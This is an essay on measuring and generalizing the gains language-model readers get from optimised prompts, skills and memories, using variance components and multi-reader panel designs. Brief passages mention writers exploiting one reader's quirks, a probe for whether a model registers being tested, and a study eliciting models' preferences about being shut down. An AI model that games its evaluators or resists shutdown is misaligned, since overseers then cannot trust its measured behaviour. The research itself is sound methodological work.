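Continuing an argument and checking one are different tasks for a reader. Roytburg and colleagues tested checking by asking weak models to judge whether complete traces were right or wrong, including traces into which a larger model had inserted an error. In mathematics, the judges' precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) correlated strongly with the writer's transfer utility, at 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones when Phi-3-Mini was the judge. In graduate-level science, a correlation of 0.77 for inserted errors fell to −0.09 after adjusting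 for length. The proposed reason is that a weak reader can check a calculation from the page but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know.

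## Experiments on text optimised for one reader or for several

If we select or optimise texts by their gains on one reader, part of the winning text's lead won't carry over to other readers. When we choose among existing texts, the variance components predict how much of the lead carries over. They predict this less reliably when a model writes new texts to raise the score.

### Choosing the best of 100 texts

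Suppose the content component is 4 and the interaction component is 9, as in the example with 40 texts, and we have averaged away the noise over repeated runs. We try 100 texts on one reader and keep the best. A text's lead over the average text for this reader is its content effect plus its interaction with the reader, so the leads have a variance of 13 and a standard deviation of 3.61 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so we expect the chosen text to lead by 2.51 × 3.61, or about 9.0 points.

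Content accounts for 4/13 of the variance in these leads, so the chosen text's expected content effect is 9.0 × 4/13, or about 2.8 points. A new reader's interaction with the text is zero on average, so the text should score about 2.8 points higher than an average text with that reader.

If we choose by the average of $m$ readers, and $z$ is 2.51 for 100 texts, the two leads are

$$\text{on the panel: } z\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_{cr}^2}{m}},\qquad \text{with a new reader: } \frac{z\,\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{cr}^2/m}}.$$

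| Readers used to choose | Lead on those readers | Expected lead with a new reader |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

When more readers score the texts, the winning text has a smaller measured lead over the average text, but it does better with new readers. With a single reader, we would need to test about 10,000 texts to find one that scores 4.3 points above average with a new reader, and its measured lead would be 13.9 points. With six readers, we would need only 600 pairings of text and reader to find an equally good text.

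The calculation assumes that content effects and interactions are normal and independent of each other, that the 100 texts are independent draws, and that the new reader comes from the same population as the readers used to choose. Six models from one family may share quirks, and would then offer less protection than six independent readers.

### Why training can do worse

Another approach is to train the writer instead of choosing from a fixed set of texts. *DSSR*, the method in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026), has a model write several candidate summaries of an agent's situation, measures how well a frozen reader makes later decisions from each one, and trains the writer to prefer the better candidates. After many rounds, the writer can produce texts unlike any we used to estimate the components.

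Ordinary texts may hardly vary in their use of some odd phrase, so one reader's unusual response to it adds almost nothing to the interaction component. But a writer that discovers this response can use the phrase in every text. Suppose that, among the texts that training can produce, the interaction component is 36 instead of 9 and the content component is still 4. The best of 100 texts chosen by one reader's scores will then score 15.9 points above average with that reader, but only 1.6 points above average with a new reader.

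Training can also make texts worse for other readers, for example by removing material that the training reader doesn't need but others do. The formula doesn't allow for this because it treats content and interaction as independent. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the example in a prompt for each of six models and then ran every shortened prompt on the other five. The shortened prompts usually worked on the other models, but at temperature 0 the one for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.

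Reader models differ in which sentences affect their answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from prompts with yes-or-no questions and measured the change in 11 models' log-odds. For the median pair of models, one model's changes explained 45% of the variance in the other's, compared with 72% for their answers to the full prompts.

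We therefore have to estimate the components again on the optimised texts. This requires several texts optimised independently, preferably for different readers, with every reader reading all of them. Cells that pair a reader with the text optimised for it aren't random pairings, so we should analyse them separately.

### Prompts optimised on one model

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve a prompt by running it on a few training examples and having a language model revise it after reading the transcripts and feedback. They keep any prompt that does best on at least one example, so that the search doesn't get stuck on an early success. They optimised prompts for six tasks on Qwen3-8B and then used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The table gives gains over the starting prompts, in points:

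| Task | Qwen's prompts on Qwen | Qwen's prompts on GPT | GPT's own prompts on GPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 17.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.6 | 9.0 | 12.2 |

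The prompts optimised on Qwen clearly transferred to GPT-4.1 Mini. They improved its scores almost as much as Qwen's, and 74% as much as the prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They also helped it more than prompts that three competing methods had optimised on it. But half of the average gain came from HotpotQA, and on the two mathematics tests the transferred prompts gave only 28% of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts.

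The starting prompts could be improved a lot in ways that would help any reader. For one step of the HotpotQA system, the starting prompt named only the inputs and the output. The prompt optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini explained that the step should search for documents the first search had missed.

Each model revised its own prompts, so GPT-4.1 Mini's advantage with its own prompts may come from a match between prompt and reader or from GPT-4.1 Mini being the better writer. Giving its prompts to Qwen would help to separate the two explanations.

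Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, come closer to a crossed design. They tested the best prompt found for each of seven models on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles. Of the 49 pairings of a prompt with a model other than the one it was found for, 31 scored higher than the same model did with a one-sentence instruction, 16 scored lower and two scored the same.

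The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimised on, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. Only the prompt optimised on Jev 1.13 helped all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than the 16.3% average of the best method that optimised on DeepSeek itself. Jev picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing an answer, so its prompt couldn't gain anything by correcting the answer format. This may have favoured general chess advice, though one prompt is little evidence. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their accuracy on these same puzzles, which exaggerates each prompt's gain on its own model.

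Gains can also transfer only in part. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), system prompts that made answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more varied gave Qwen3-1.7B only 64% to 67% of the diversity increase it got from its own prompts. Prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B, however, helped two much larger Qwen models on all six measures of diversity and novelty.

Results with older models were sometimes much worse. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a study by Lu and colleagues (2022), in which rankings of prompts correlated at only 0.05 between a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. Wang and colleagues call the problem *model drifting* in *PromptBridge* (2025), a paper about transferring prompts between models.

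A prompt can also transfer when it makes no sense to people. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimised 100 prompts on the model Vicuna to reproduce the effect of ordinary prompts, then tested them on other models. The optimised prompts were mostly unintelligible, but on every model except Claude 3 Haiku, over half of them produced responses that GPT-4 judged fully faithful to the original prompt. Strange wording alone therefore does not show that a text depends on one reader's quirks. Transfer can also fail, as with the spurious prompts that Batorski and colleagues found on OLMo, which made two other models perform worse.

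### Skill files optimised on one model

Skills, the guidance documents that agents consult, have on average helped every reader tested so far, even when not optimised for a particular model. In *SkillsBench*, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains of 4.1 to 25.7 points across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

Optimised skills can transfer very well to other models. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to develop skills for the same benchmark. The skills raised Opus's pass rate by 40.5 points and the pass rates of six other models, from five providers, by about 35 to 44 points. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from four other agents raised Kimi K3's first-attempt success rate on simulated robot tasks from 12% to between 42% and 66%. On a real robot, skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's successes in 30 trials from 4 to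 21.

Several other tests used models from only one family. *SkillOpt* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.4 to two smaller versions of the model and found gains of 3.0 to 9.4 points. *Branch2Skill* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 and found gains of 10.7 to 31.8 points. The largest gain was for GPT-5.5, which was not a held-out reader because it had also written the skills.

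A reader model doesn't always score highest with its own skills. GPT-5.2 did better with skills it had developed itself (69.8%) than with those from Opus (65.0%). But in *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 71.8% on spreadsheet tasks with a skill optimised on the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and 69.4% with one optimised on GPT-5.4 itself. *WikiSkill* (2026) also found that skills from other models often beat a model's own, and that stronger models didn't always produce better skills. Where another model's skills did harm, it attributes this to workarounds for one model's particular problems.

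Some measures of transfer are hard to interpret. *SkillAdam* (2026) reports that its skills retained 81.3% of their performance when moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 76.2% for SkillOpt's. These percentages are ratios of scores, not of gains. If a skill brings the first model to 80% but does nothing for the second, which scores 60% with or without it, retention is still 75%.

An optimised text can help a new reader even if the benefit of optimisation doesn't transfer, because a gain over having no text includes the overall mean $\mu$, the benefit of an average text. The predictions in the first table concern a text's lead over an average one. To test whether the benefit of optimisation transfers, we need to compare the optimised text with an ordinary one on the new reader.

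### A memory writer trained on one reader

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for memories in *UMEM*. Their writer model reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task, writes a lesson and decides how to update the memory store. During training, Qwen3-8B answers three similar questions with and without the new memory. The reward is the average change in correctness, plus a bonus if a correct answer gets shorter.

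They then used the writer with two agents that had no part in its training. The table gives average scores over six measures for a writer with 4 billion parameters:

| Agent | No memory | Untrained writer | Trained writer | Effect of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B (used in training) | 47.3 | 47.0 | 50.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 | +4.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 49.1 | 50.9 | 55.5 | +4.6 |

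GPT-5.1 gained 12.4 points over having no memory, while Qwen3-8B gained only 3.6. But GPT-5.1 already showed most of that gain with the untrained writer. Training the writer had a similar effect on all three agents, with no sign of an extra advantage for the agent used in training.

This shows that a way of writing can transfer between agents, but not that a text can. The writer produced new memories from each agent's own attempts, so the three agents never read the same store. Exchanging the finished stores between agents would test whether the texts transfer. The averages also have no standard errors, and one test set has only 60 problems.

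Scoring each memory on similar questions seems to matter for new readers as well as new tasks. Without it, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the 60 competition problems fell from 51.7% to 41.7%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 58.3% to 55.0%. These drops are only six and two problems, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Skills can also be developed from the work of several models. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), such skills reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from any single model's work. The benefit could come from more varied experience of the tasks as well as from avoiding one model's quirks.

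### Training on two readers at once

Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL.PNG*, tested a reward averaged over readers, using images instead of text. They started with a plain grey square and adjusted its pixels to make a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) more likely to give the right answers. They then included the finished image with every question.

An image optimised on Qwen3.5-4B raised that model's score by up to 25.8 points on four benchmarks. It changed Gemma-4-E4B's scores by −2.0 to +1.7 points, and those of Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3 by −2.1 to +2.8. Random-noise images had effects of about this size, so essentially none of the gain transferred, even to Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model of the same family.

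They then optimised one image on Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma together. It raised Gemma's score by 11.7 to 35.1 points on three of the four benchmarks, and Qwen3.5-4B did better with it on all four than with the image optimised on Qwen3.5-4B alone. Training runs that differed only in random seed varied by up to 14 points, so some of Qwen3.5-4B's gain over its earlier image could be luck. The two held-out models still did not benefit.

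If the content component were 4 and the content-by-reader component 9, an image chosen on two readers' scores should have kept nearly half of its lead with a new reader. The lead didn't transfer, which suggests that the content component is close to zero for these images. An image with tens of thousands of pixels may have room for a separate signal for each of two readers, so it can be optimised on both without containing anything they share. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma called the joint image noise or corrupted in 1% and 3% of their answers, compared with 77% and 32% for the held-out models.

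Text seems less prone to this. A text skill developed on Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt's method raised the scores of all three other models by 1.9 to 5.9 points on one benchmark, but had no significant effect on their scores on other benchmarks.

### Rewards built from a panel

Averaging is one of several ways to turn a panel's gains into a single reward. These three invented texts show how much the choice can matter:

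| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text D | 36 | 0 | 0 | **12** | 0 | −8.8 |
| Text E | 20 | 7 | 6 | 11 | **6** | 3.2 |
| Text F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The *mean* of the panel's gains is the expected gain for a reader picked at random from the panel. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, it is also the best combination of those gains for choosing a text for a new reader. A writer can exploit the mean by specialising in one reader, as in text D.

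The mean also gives the most influence to readers whose gains vary the most. Seeth and colleagues therefore scaled each model's contribution to the same size before averaging. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) addressed the same problem when combining rewards for length, writing quality and format, by comparing each candidate with the others on each reward separately before averaging. But rescaling readers' contributions also gives more weight to a reader whose small differences are mostly noise.

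The *minimum* sets the reward to the gain of the reader that benefits least, which makes sense if harming any reader is unacceptable. But if one reader gains less than the others from every text, the writer is in effect trained on that reader alone and can exploit its quirks. The minimum can also encourage texts that do nothing. An empty text scores 0, while a text that helps five readers by 20 points and harms the sixth by 1 scores -1.

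Subtracting a *penalty for spread* rewards similar gains for all readers, but the easiest way to reduce the spread may be to reduce the largest gains. Text F gets the higher reward even though text E is better for every reader. If one strong reader is near its ceiling, the penalty also discourages large gains for the other readers.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) tested a related reward with languages in place of readers. The reward combined average accuracy, the variance of accuracy between languages and two other measures. Optimising all four together improved several of them, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalising variance.

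A *rotating panel* uses a few readers at a time from a larger pool. Over many steps it rewards the same thing as the mean over the whole pool, so a writer can still gain by specialising in some of the readers. Each step needs fewer scores than using the whole pool would, so the pool can be larger. In the first table, going from six readers to 18 raised the expected lead with a new reader from 4.3 to 4.7 points, though noisier scores would offset some of that gain. The same readers still need to score all the texts that compete at a given step, as in any crossed design. If the readers change too slowly, the writer can adapt to the current ones and lose what worked for the earlier ones.

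A writer can exploit all four rewards by including something different for each reader. The joint image raised the scores of both its training models by more than 6 points on three benchmarks, so the minimum reward would also have been high there. A larger pool of readers and a strict length limit should make this harder, but detecting it still requires readers that were not used in training.

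## Choosing the panel and deciding whom it speaks for

Which models belong on a panel depends on the claim the panel has to support. A company choosing a text for the six models it runs can treat those readers as fixed. A research group that tests the same six to learn about language models in general is using them as a sample, so its margin of error has to be wider. In the example with 40 texts, treating the readers as a sample instead of as fixed alone lowered the generalizability coefficient from 0.85 to 0.62.

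### How radiologists handle the choice

Radiology researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. To compare two kinds of scan, they run *multi-reader, multi-case studies*, in which several radiologists interpret both kinds from the same patients. The kinds of scan correspond to texts, the radiologists to readers, and the patients to tasks. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a radiologist rates a random patient with the disease as more suspicious than a random patient without it, counting ties as half.

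An AUC describes a whole set of patients, so there is no score for each patient to put into an analysis of variance. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz found a way around this in 1992 with the jackknife, a method that leaves out one case at a time, as *Significance Testing using the DBM Method* describes. With $K$ patients, they recompute the AUC without patient $k$ and give that patient the *pseudovalue*

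$$K\,\text{AUC}-(K-1)\,\text{AUC}_{(-k)}.$$

A patient whose removal lowers the AUC gets a high pseudovalue. The pseudovalues then go into an ordinary analysis of variance. The same method would work for a panel whose score is defined only over a whole set of tasks, such as an F1 score.

Obuchowski and Rockette proposed analysing the AUCs directly. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, cover both methods and treat Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz's as a special case of Obuchowski and Rockette's. The AUC of radiologist $j$ with scan type $i$ is

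$$\theta_{ij}=\mu+\tau_i+R_j+(\tau R)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where the errors are correlated because all the radiologists see the same patients. With $r$ radiologists, the squared standard error of the difference between two types of scan is

$$\frac{2}{r}\Big[\sigma^2_{\tau R}+\sigma^2_\varepsilon-\text{Cov}_1+(r-1)(\text{Cov}_2-\text{Cov}_3)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\tau R}$ is the variance of the interaction between scan type and radiologist. $\text{Cov}_1$ is the covariance between one radiologist's errors on the two scan types, $\text{Cov}_2$ between two radiologists' errors on the same type, and $\text{Cov}_3$ between two radiologists' errors on different types.

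If the radiologists are fixed, only the $\sigma^2_{\tau R}$ term drops out of the formula. Adding radiologists does not shrink the $\text{Cov}_2-\text{Cov}_3$ term, because that term comes from the choice of patients. It corresponds to the variation in a text's usefulness between tasks.

Hillis and Schartz use data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan to calculate how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With five radiologists, the study would need 126 patients for a claim about those five and 213 for a claim about radiologists like them. With eight radiologists, the wider claim would need only 134 patients, but with three, even 2,000 would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about a population of readers, and a fixed-reader analysis if there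 are fewer.

Treating readers as fixed or as a sample can also change which results are significant. In *Evaluation of deep-learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five observers rated the quality of images made with a new method and a standard one. The researchers treated the observers as fixed because there were so few of them, then repeated the analysis treating them as a sample. In the second analysis, the new method's advantage at the full radiation dose was no longer significant on two of the quality questions, but its advantages at the lower dose remained.

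Researchers who study language models often make the narrower calculation without saying so. Anand notes that careful researchers today typically resample only the test items. In his data, this made the margins of error for a single judge model too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it left out the differences between judges.

Some claims fall between the two. Suppose a company uses 12 models and tests nine of them, chosen at random. If the interaction component is 9 and there is no noise, nine readers from an unlimited population would leave an error variance of 9/9 = 1 in a text's panel average. Because only three of the company's models are untested, that variance is multiplied by 1 − 9/12, which gives 0.25. It falls to zero if the company tests all 12.

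### Readers from the same family

The calculations so far treat each reader as an independent draw, but readers from the same family may respond to a text in similar ways. We can split the interaction component into a part that varies between families, $\sigma^2_{cf}$, and a part that varies between readers within a family, $\sigma^2_{cw}$. With $m$ readers spread evenly over $f$ families, and enough runs to average away the noise, the coefficient is

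$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{cf}}{f}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{cw}}{m}}.$$

Suppose the content component is 4 and the interaction component of 9 consists of 6 between families and 3 within them. The table compares three panels of nine readers:

| Nine readers from | Error in the panel average | True coefficient | Coefficient if the analyst ignores families |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
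| Nine families | 6/9 + 3/9 = 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three families | 6/3 + 3/9 = 2.33 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| One family | 6/1 + 3/9 = 6.33 | 0.39 | 0.97 |

Going from nine families to three lowers the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.63. Adding more readers from the same three families raises it only slightly, because the 6/3 term stays in the denominator and limits the coefficient to 4/(4 + 6/3), or 0.67.

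The last column moves in the opposite direction. As the number of families falls, an analyst who treats the nine readers as independent sees them agree more and concludes that the panel is more reliable. With three families, the ordinary two-way analysis would give an average content component of 5.5 instead of 4.

An analysis that includes families avoids this error. For three families with three readers each, the mean squares would on average be 57 for content, 21 for content by family and 3 for content by reader within families. The variance components are (57 − 21)/9 = 4 for content, (21 − 3)/3 = 6 for content by family and 3 for content by reader within families. The analysis requires at least two families, at least one of which must supply two or more readers. If every reader comes from a different family, the two parts of the interaction can't be separated, but they don't need to be,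 because every reader is a new draw from both.

It is still unclear how large the family effect is for gains from reading. In a related measurement by Anand, five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after he removed differences in how they used the rating scale. If that figure is a ratio of variances, it can be compared with the ratio in the example, (6 + 3)/3 = 3, where the family effect is somewhat stronger than in his data. He also found that mixing families did not reduce the number of judges he needed. With only five judges, neither result is precise.

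Deciding what counts as a family takes some care, since a developer's name can be misleading. Hermes 3 from Nous Research and Llama 3.1-70B from Meta have different developers but the same base weights. Conversely, the same model doesn't become a new reader in any useful sense because another company hosts it. When Anand sent judgments to one model through two providers, the two versions differed by only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did. (Hosting still belongs in the reader's configuration, because a provider may change its settings.)

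### Quirks that every reader shares

In the one-family panel, the ordinary analysis estimates a content component of 10, which is the true content component, 4, plus the family part of the interaction, 6. A text that suits the family suits all nine readers, so its scores look the same as a good text's.

More data from the same panel wouldn't help. Suppose text $i$ gets an extra $q_i$ points from every reader on the panel but not from models elsewhere. The expected gains are then

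$$\mu+(c_i+q_i)+r_j+(cr)_{ij}.$$

Only the sum $c_i+q_i$ appears in the table. A content effect of 6 with no quirk gives the same gains as no content effect with a quirk of 6, so no analysis of these gains can distinguish them. More texts, tasks or runs would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

The same limit applies to a panel from nine model families if the target population includes readers unlike any of them. For example, a text that restates the question may help any model that processes text from left to right. This is a problem if the claim is about people rather than models that work the same way.

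Testing whether the panel's results generalize requires readers outside the panel. If these new readers come from the target population, regressing each text's average gain for them on its average gain for the panel should give a slope equal to the generalizability coefficient. For the one-family panel, the analyst would expect a slope of 0.97, but readers from other families would give a slope of about 0.39.

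### Lessons from reliability studies in 2026

Several recent studies apply generalizability theory to language models. They measure models, prompts or judges rather than gains from reading, so we can't use their coefficients to decide how many readers a panel needs. But they contain or identify design mistakes that would affect a panel of readers in the same way.

One mistake is to count every combination of model and prompt as an independent reader. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows the effect with a score that estimates how strongly a model's internal activity registers that it is being tested. The score compares the model's activity on prompts that announce a test with its activity on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs. The coefficient for comparing four models was 0.629 when the analysis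 treated the pairs as 36 independent draws, but 0.257 when it accounted for their reuse of the same 12 framings. A panel of 36 readers made from six models and six prompts would have the same problem, because its readers would share models and prompts.

Noël's data also include an extreme case in which adding test items barely helps. With one pair of framings and one sample of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. These figures are rough because they come from only four models in one family. The same broad pattern held when he tested two other series of models, but the coefficients ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three series.

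Collecting many answers doesn't make up for using few models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered either directly or through one of three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into several calls. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from useless to quite reliable. The interval is probably this wide mainly because there were so few models and benchmarks, and more answers from the same six models would do little to narrow it.

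Gringras's results also show why the definition of a reader has to include its configuration. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold split each question into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the models were no longer answering quite the same question. Opposite effects like these nearly cancel in an average, so a scaffold can matter for individual models even though the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes.

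Missing answers can change which models a result covers. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five methods to elicit eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. All eight had passed a screening test with a threshold set in advance, but three gave too few usable answers in the main study, so Hung left them out of the main analysis. One was Claude, whose developer publishes assessments of its models' welfare. Hung had fixed the rule for incomplete data beforehand and so could not choose exclusions to suit the result, but the remaining five models still represent only models that answer such questions.

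For those models, the coefficient for generalizing a ranking of outcomes to new methods was 0.348. Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. A panel with a low coefficient may likewise need far more readers than anyone can assemble. In that case, a narrower claim is better.

Improving the measurement can reduce the number of models a panel needs. With a general scoring guide, Anand needed 18 judges to reach 0.80 on 30 MT-Bench questions, but only three with the benchmark's own instructions, rating scale and reference answers. Clearer tasks or more precise scoring might also reduce the number of readers needed, though nobody appears to have tested this for gains.

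### Models that make the same mistakes

Readers from different families may still have a lot in common. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) describes a study in which Goel and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

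Correlated errors affect gains because a text can only correct answers that were wrong without it. Suppose a text supplies a fact that every reader on the panel lacks but half of the target population already knows. If the text adds 10 points for each reader who lacks the fact, the panel's average gain is 10 points and the population's is 5. A researcher couldn't detect this difference from the panel's results, because its readers agree with each other.

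Nakayashiki and Watanabe's July 2026 study compared 18 models from 11 developers. Each model ranked the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and the top fifth counted as its chosen sentences. The agreement score is the share of chosen sentences that two models have in common, minus the share expected from the sentences' lengths and positions. It was 0.056 for a typical pair of models from 2024 and 0.178 for a typical pair from 2026. Most of the 2026 models were also closed, and half were from the frontier tier, so the study can't separate the effects of age, openness and capability. Older models may also agree less with others because they are less consistent. Agreement between two runs of the same model was 0.101 for GPT-4o and 0.272 for GPT-5.4.

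Whether models came from the same developer made little difference to how well they agreed. Three versions of GPT-5.6 typically agreed with each other at 0.204, and GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 at 0.203. Those figures are 78% and 75% of the models' agreement with themselves. This doesn't fit easily with Anand's finding that judges disagree more across families, but choosing important sentences is a different task from grading answers, and the models were different too. I would still spread a panel over families, but I would not assume that nine current flagship models from nine developers are nine independent readers, especially if the claim also covers older or smaller models.

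### From models to people

Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared the models with people who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes on a web-highlighting service. Agreement between two people was typically 0.040, while the median for pairs of models was 0.093. If each reader chose 14 sentences from a 70-sentence document, two people would have about 4 in common, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 would have nearly 9. No model agreed with people detectably more than people agreed with each other.

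Part of this gap comes from how the study compared models with people. It told the models to rank sentences by importance but gave the people no instruction. When GPT-5.4 was asked instead to predict what a reader would highlight, its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 39% of its normal agreement with itself. The study also used the models' top-ranked sentences but a random selection of the sentences people had highlighted. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected the models' sentences in the same random way, the gap between the pair of GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 and a pair of people fell by half, from 0.163 to 0.082, but was still clearly above zero.

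Models can still be reasonable guides to what people highlight. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 selected 38.4% of the sentences that were most popular with readers, but only 19.9% of other sentences with similar lengths and positions. A single human reader, tested in the same way, predicted the popular sentences about as well. One model may therefore be roughly as informative as one person about what a group of readers will choose. But a second model probably adds less information than a second person would, because it tends to select the same sentences as the first model.

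Both studies concern which sentences readers select, not how much a text improves their performance. For gains, the question is how closely a text's content effect for models matches its content effect for people. Call the correlation between the two $\rho$, and suppose that content effects vary equally in both populations. If a text leads by 6 points on a panel of models with a coefficient of 0.62, its expected lead with people is

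$$6\times0.62\times\rho.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the expected lead is about 1.9 points. With unlimited model readers, the 0.62 would rise to 1 and the expected lead to 3 points, but $\rho$ would not change.

Anand saw a similar limit when he compared judges with human experts on rated summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and was flat across the last four combinations of judges and articles.

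Estimating $\rho$ requires people to read some of the same texts and do the same tasks as the models. The correlation between the people's averages and the models' averages will be lower than $\rho$, because both contain error. If the people's averages have a coefficient of 0.40 and the models' have 0.62, a $\rho$ of 0.5 will appear as $0.5\sqrt{0.40\times0.62}$, or 0.25. The human study also needs many participants, because each person can read only one version of a text. Without such a study, a result from a model panel is at most a reason to test the text on people.

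### Building a panel

Choosing a panel starts with defining the **target population**, because every later choice depends on it. The definition should specify which models the claim covers, with what prompts and tools, and over what period. For example, "models that can answer questions from a 10-page document, released in the past 18 months, with their default settings" is specific enough to sample from. If most of the intended use involves two of those models, it may be better to treat them as fixed and report their gains separately.

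The panel should cover as many model families as possible before adding a second reader from any of them. It should also span the full range of capability in the target population, since weak readers may lack the knowledge to use a text and strong readers may have little left to gain. If all the strong readers come from some families and all the weak ones from others, the effects of family and capability can't be separated. Including both a large and a small model from several families avoids this.

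A pilot provides rough estimates of the components. Suppose the components are those in the family example, with a noise component of 18 for a single run, and the pilot uses 20 texts, four families, two readers per family and two runs of each reader on each text. Its 320 runs would estimate the between-family component of 6 with a standard error of about 2.5, and the content component of 4 with a standard error of about 2.3. These estimates are precise enough for choosing between very different designs, but not for reporting as findings. The repeated runs should vary whatever the claim is meant to hold across, such as the session or the text's position in the prompt.

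The pilot's components help to divide the budget between readers and runs. Suppose that adding a reader costs as much per text as $a$ extra runs, because of set-up and the runs without a text. If every reader comes from a different family, the number of runs per reader that minimises the error for a fixed budget is

$$n=\sqrt{a\,\frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{cr}}}.$$

With a noise component of 18 and an interaction component of 9, this gives two runs if $a=2$ and four if $a=8$. If adding a reader takes almost no extra resources, one run is best. When the score is an average over tasks, adding a task usually also helps more than repeating a run. For MT-Bench, Anand calculated that the best use of 120 judgments per system was 30 questions with four judges and one run each, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions with 10 judges, again with one run each.

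Researchers should decide before the main runs how to treat refusals, empty answers and answers that exceed the length limit. Anand found that some judges returned nothing because he had set the limit too low for models that reason before answering. Researchers should fix a technical fault like this and repeat the run, but if a reader refuses a task under its normal configuration, the refusal is part of its performance and should count as a failure. No rule should exclude a reader because its gains look unusual, since that would remove the disagreement the panel is supposed to measure and make the coefficient too high.

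Some families should be held out, with no part in writing or choosing the texts, adjusting the prompts or deciding the exclusion rules. Four such families would be a sensible minimum, based on Hillis and Schartz's advice for samples of readers. For a single text, the average over four held-out readers is still noisy. With an interaction component of 9, a noise component of 18 and three runs per reader, its standard error is about 1.9 points, so it is better to use many texts and compare the slope described earlier with the panel's coefficient. If the slope is clearly lower, the panel's readers probably share something that the held-out readers don't. Once the results have influenced a choice of texts, those families are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

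The panel also has to change as developers replace their models. Anand's results depended heavily on the generation of judges. With his general scoring guide, reaching 0.80 on MT-Bench took 25 judges when the panel included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, but only five when it contained just the six current models. When new readers join a panel, they and some of the old readers should read the same texts, so that a change in the gains isn't mistaken for a change in the texts. Hosted models can disappear at short notice, so it is useful to include a few open-weight readers that will still be available for this comparison. If the old panel's averages predict the new readers' gains less well than the coefficient implies, the new readers need to rank the texts again.
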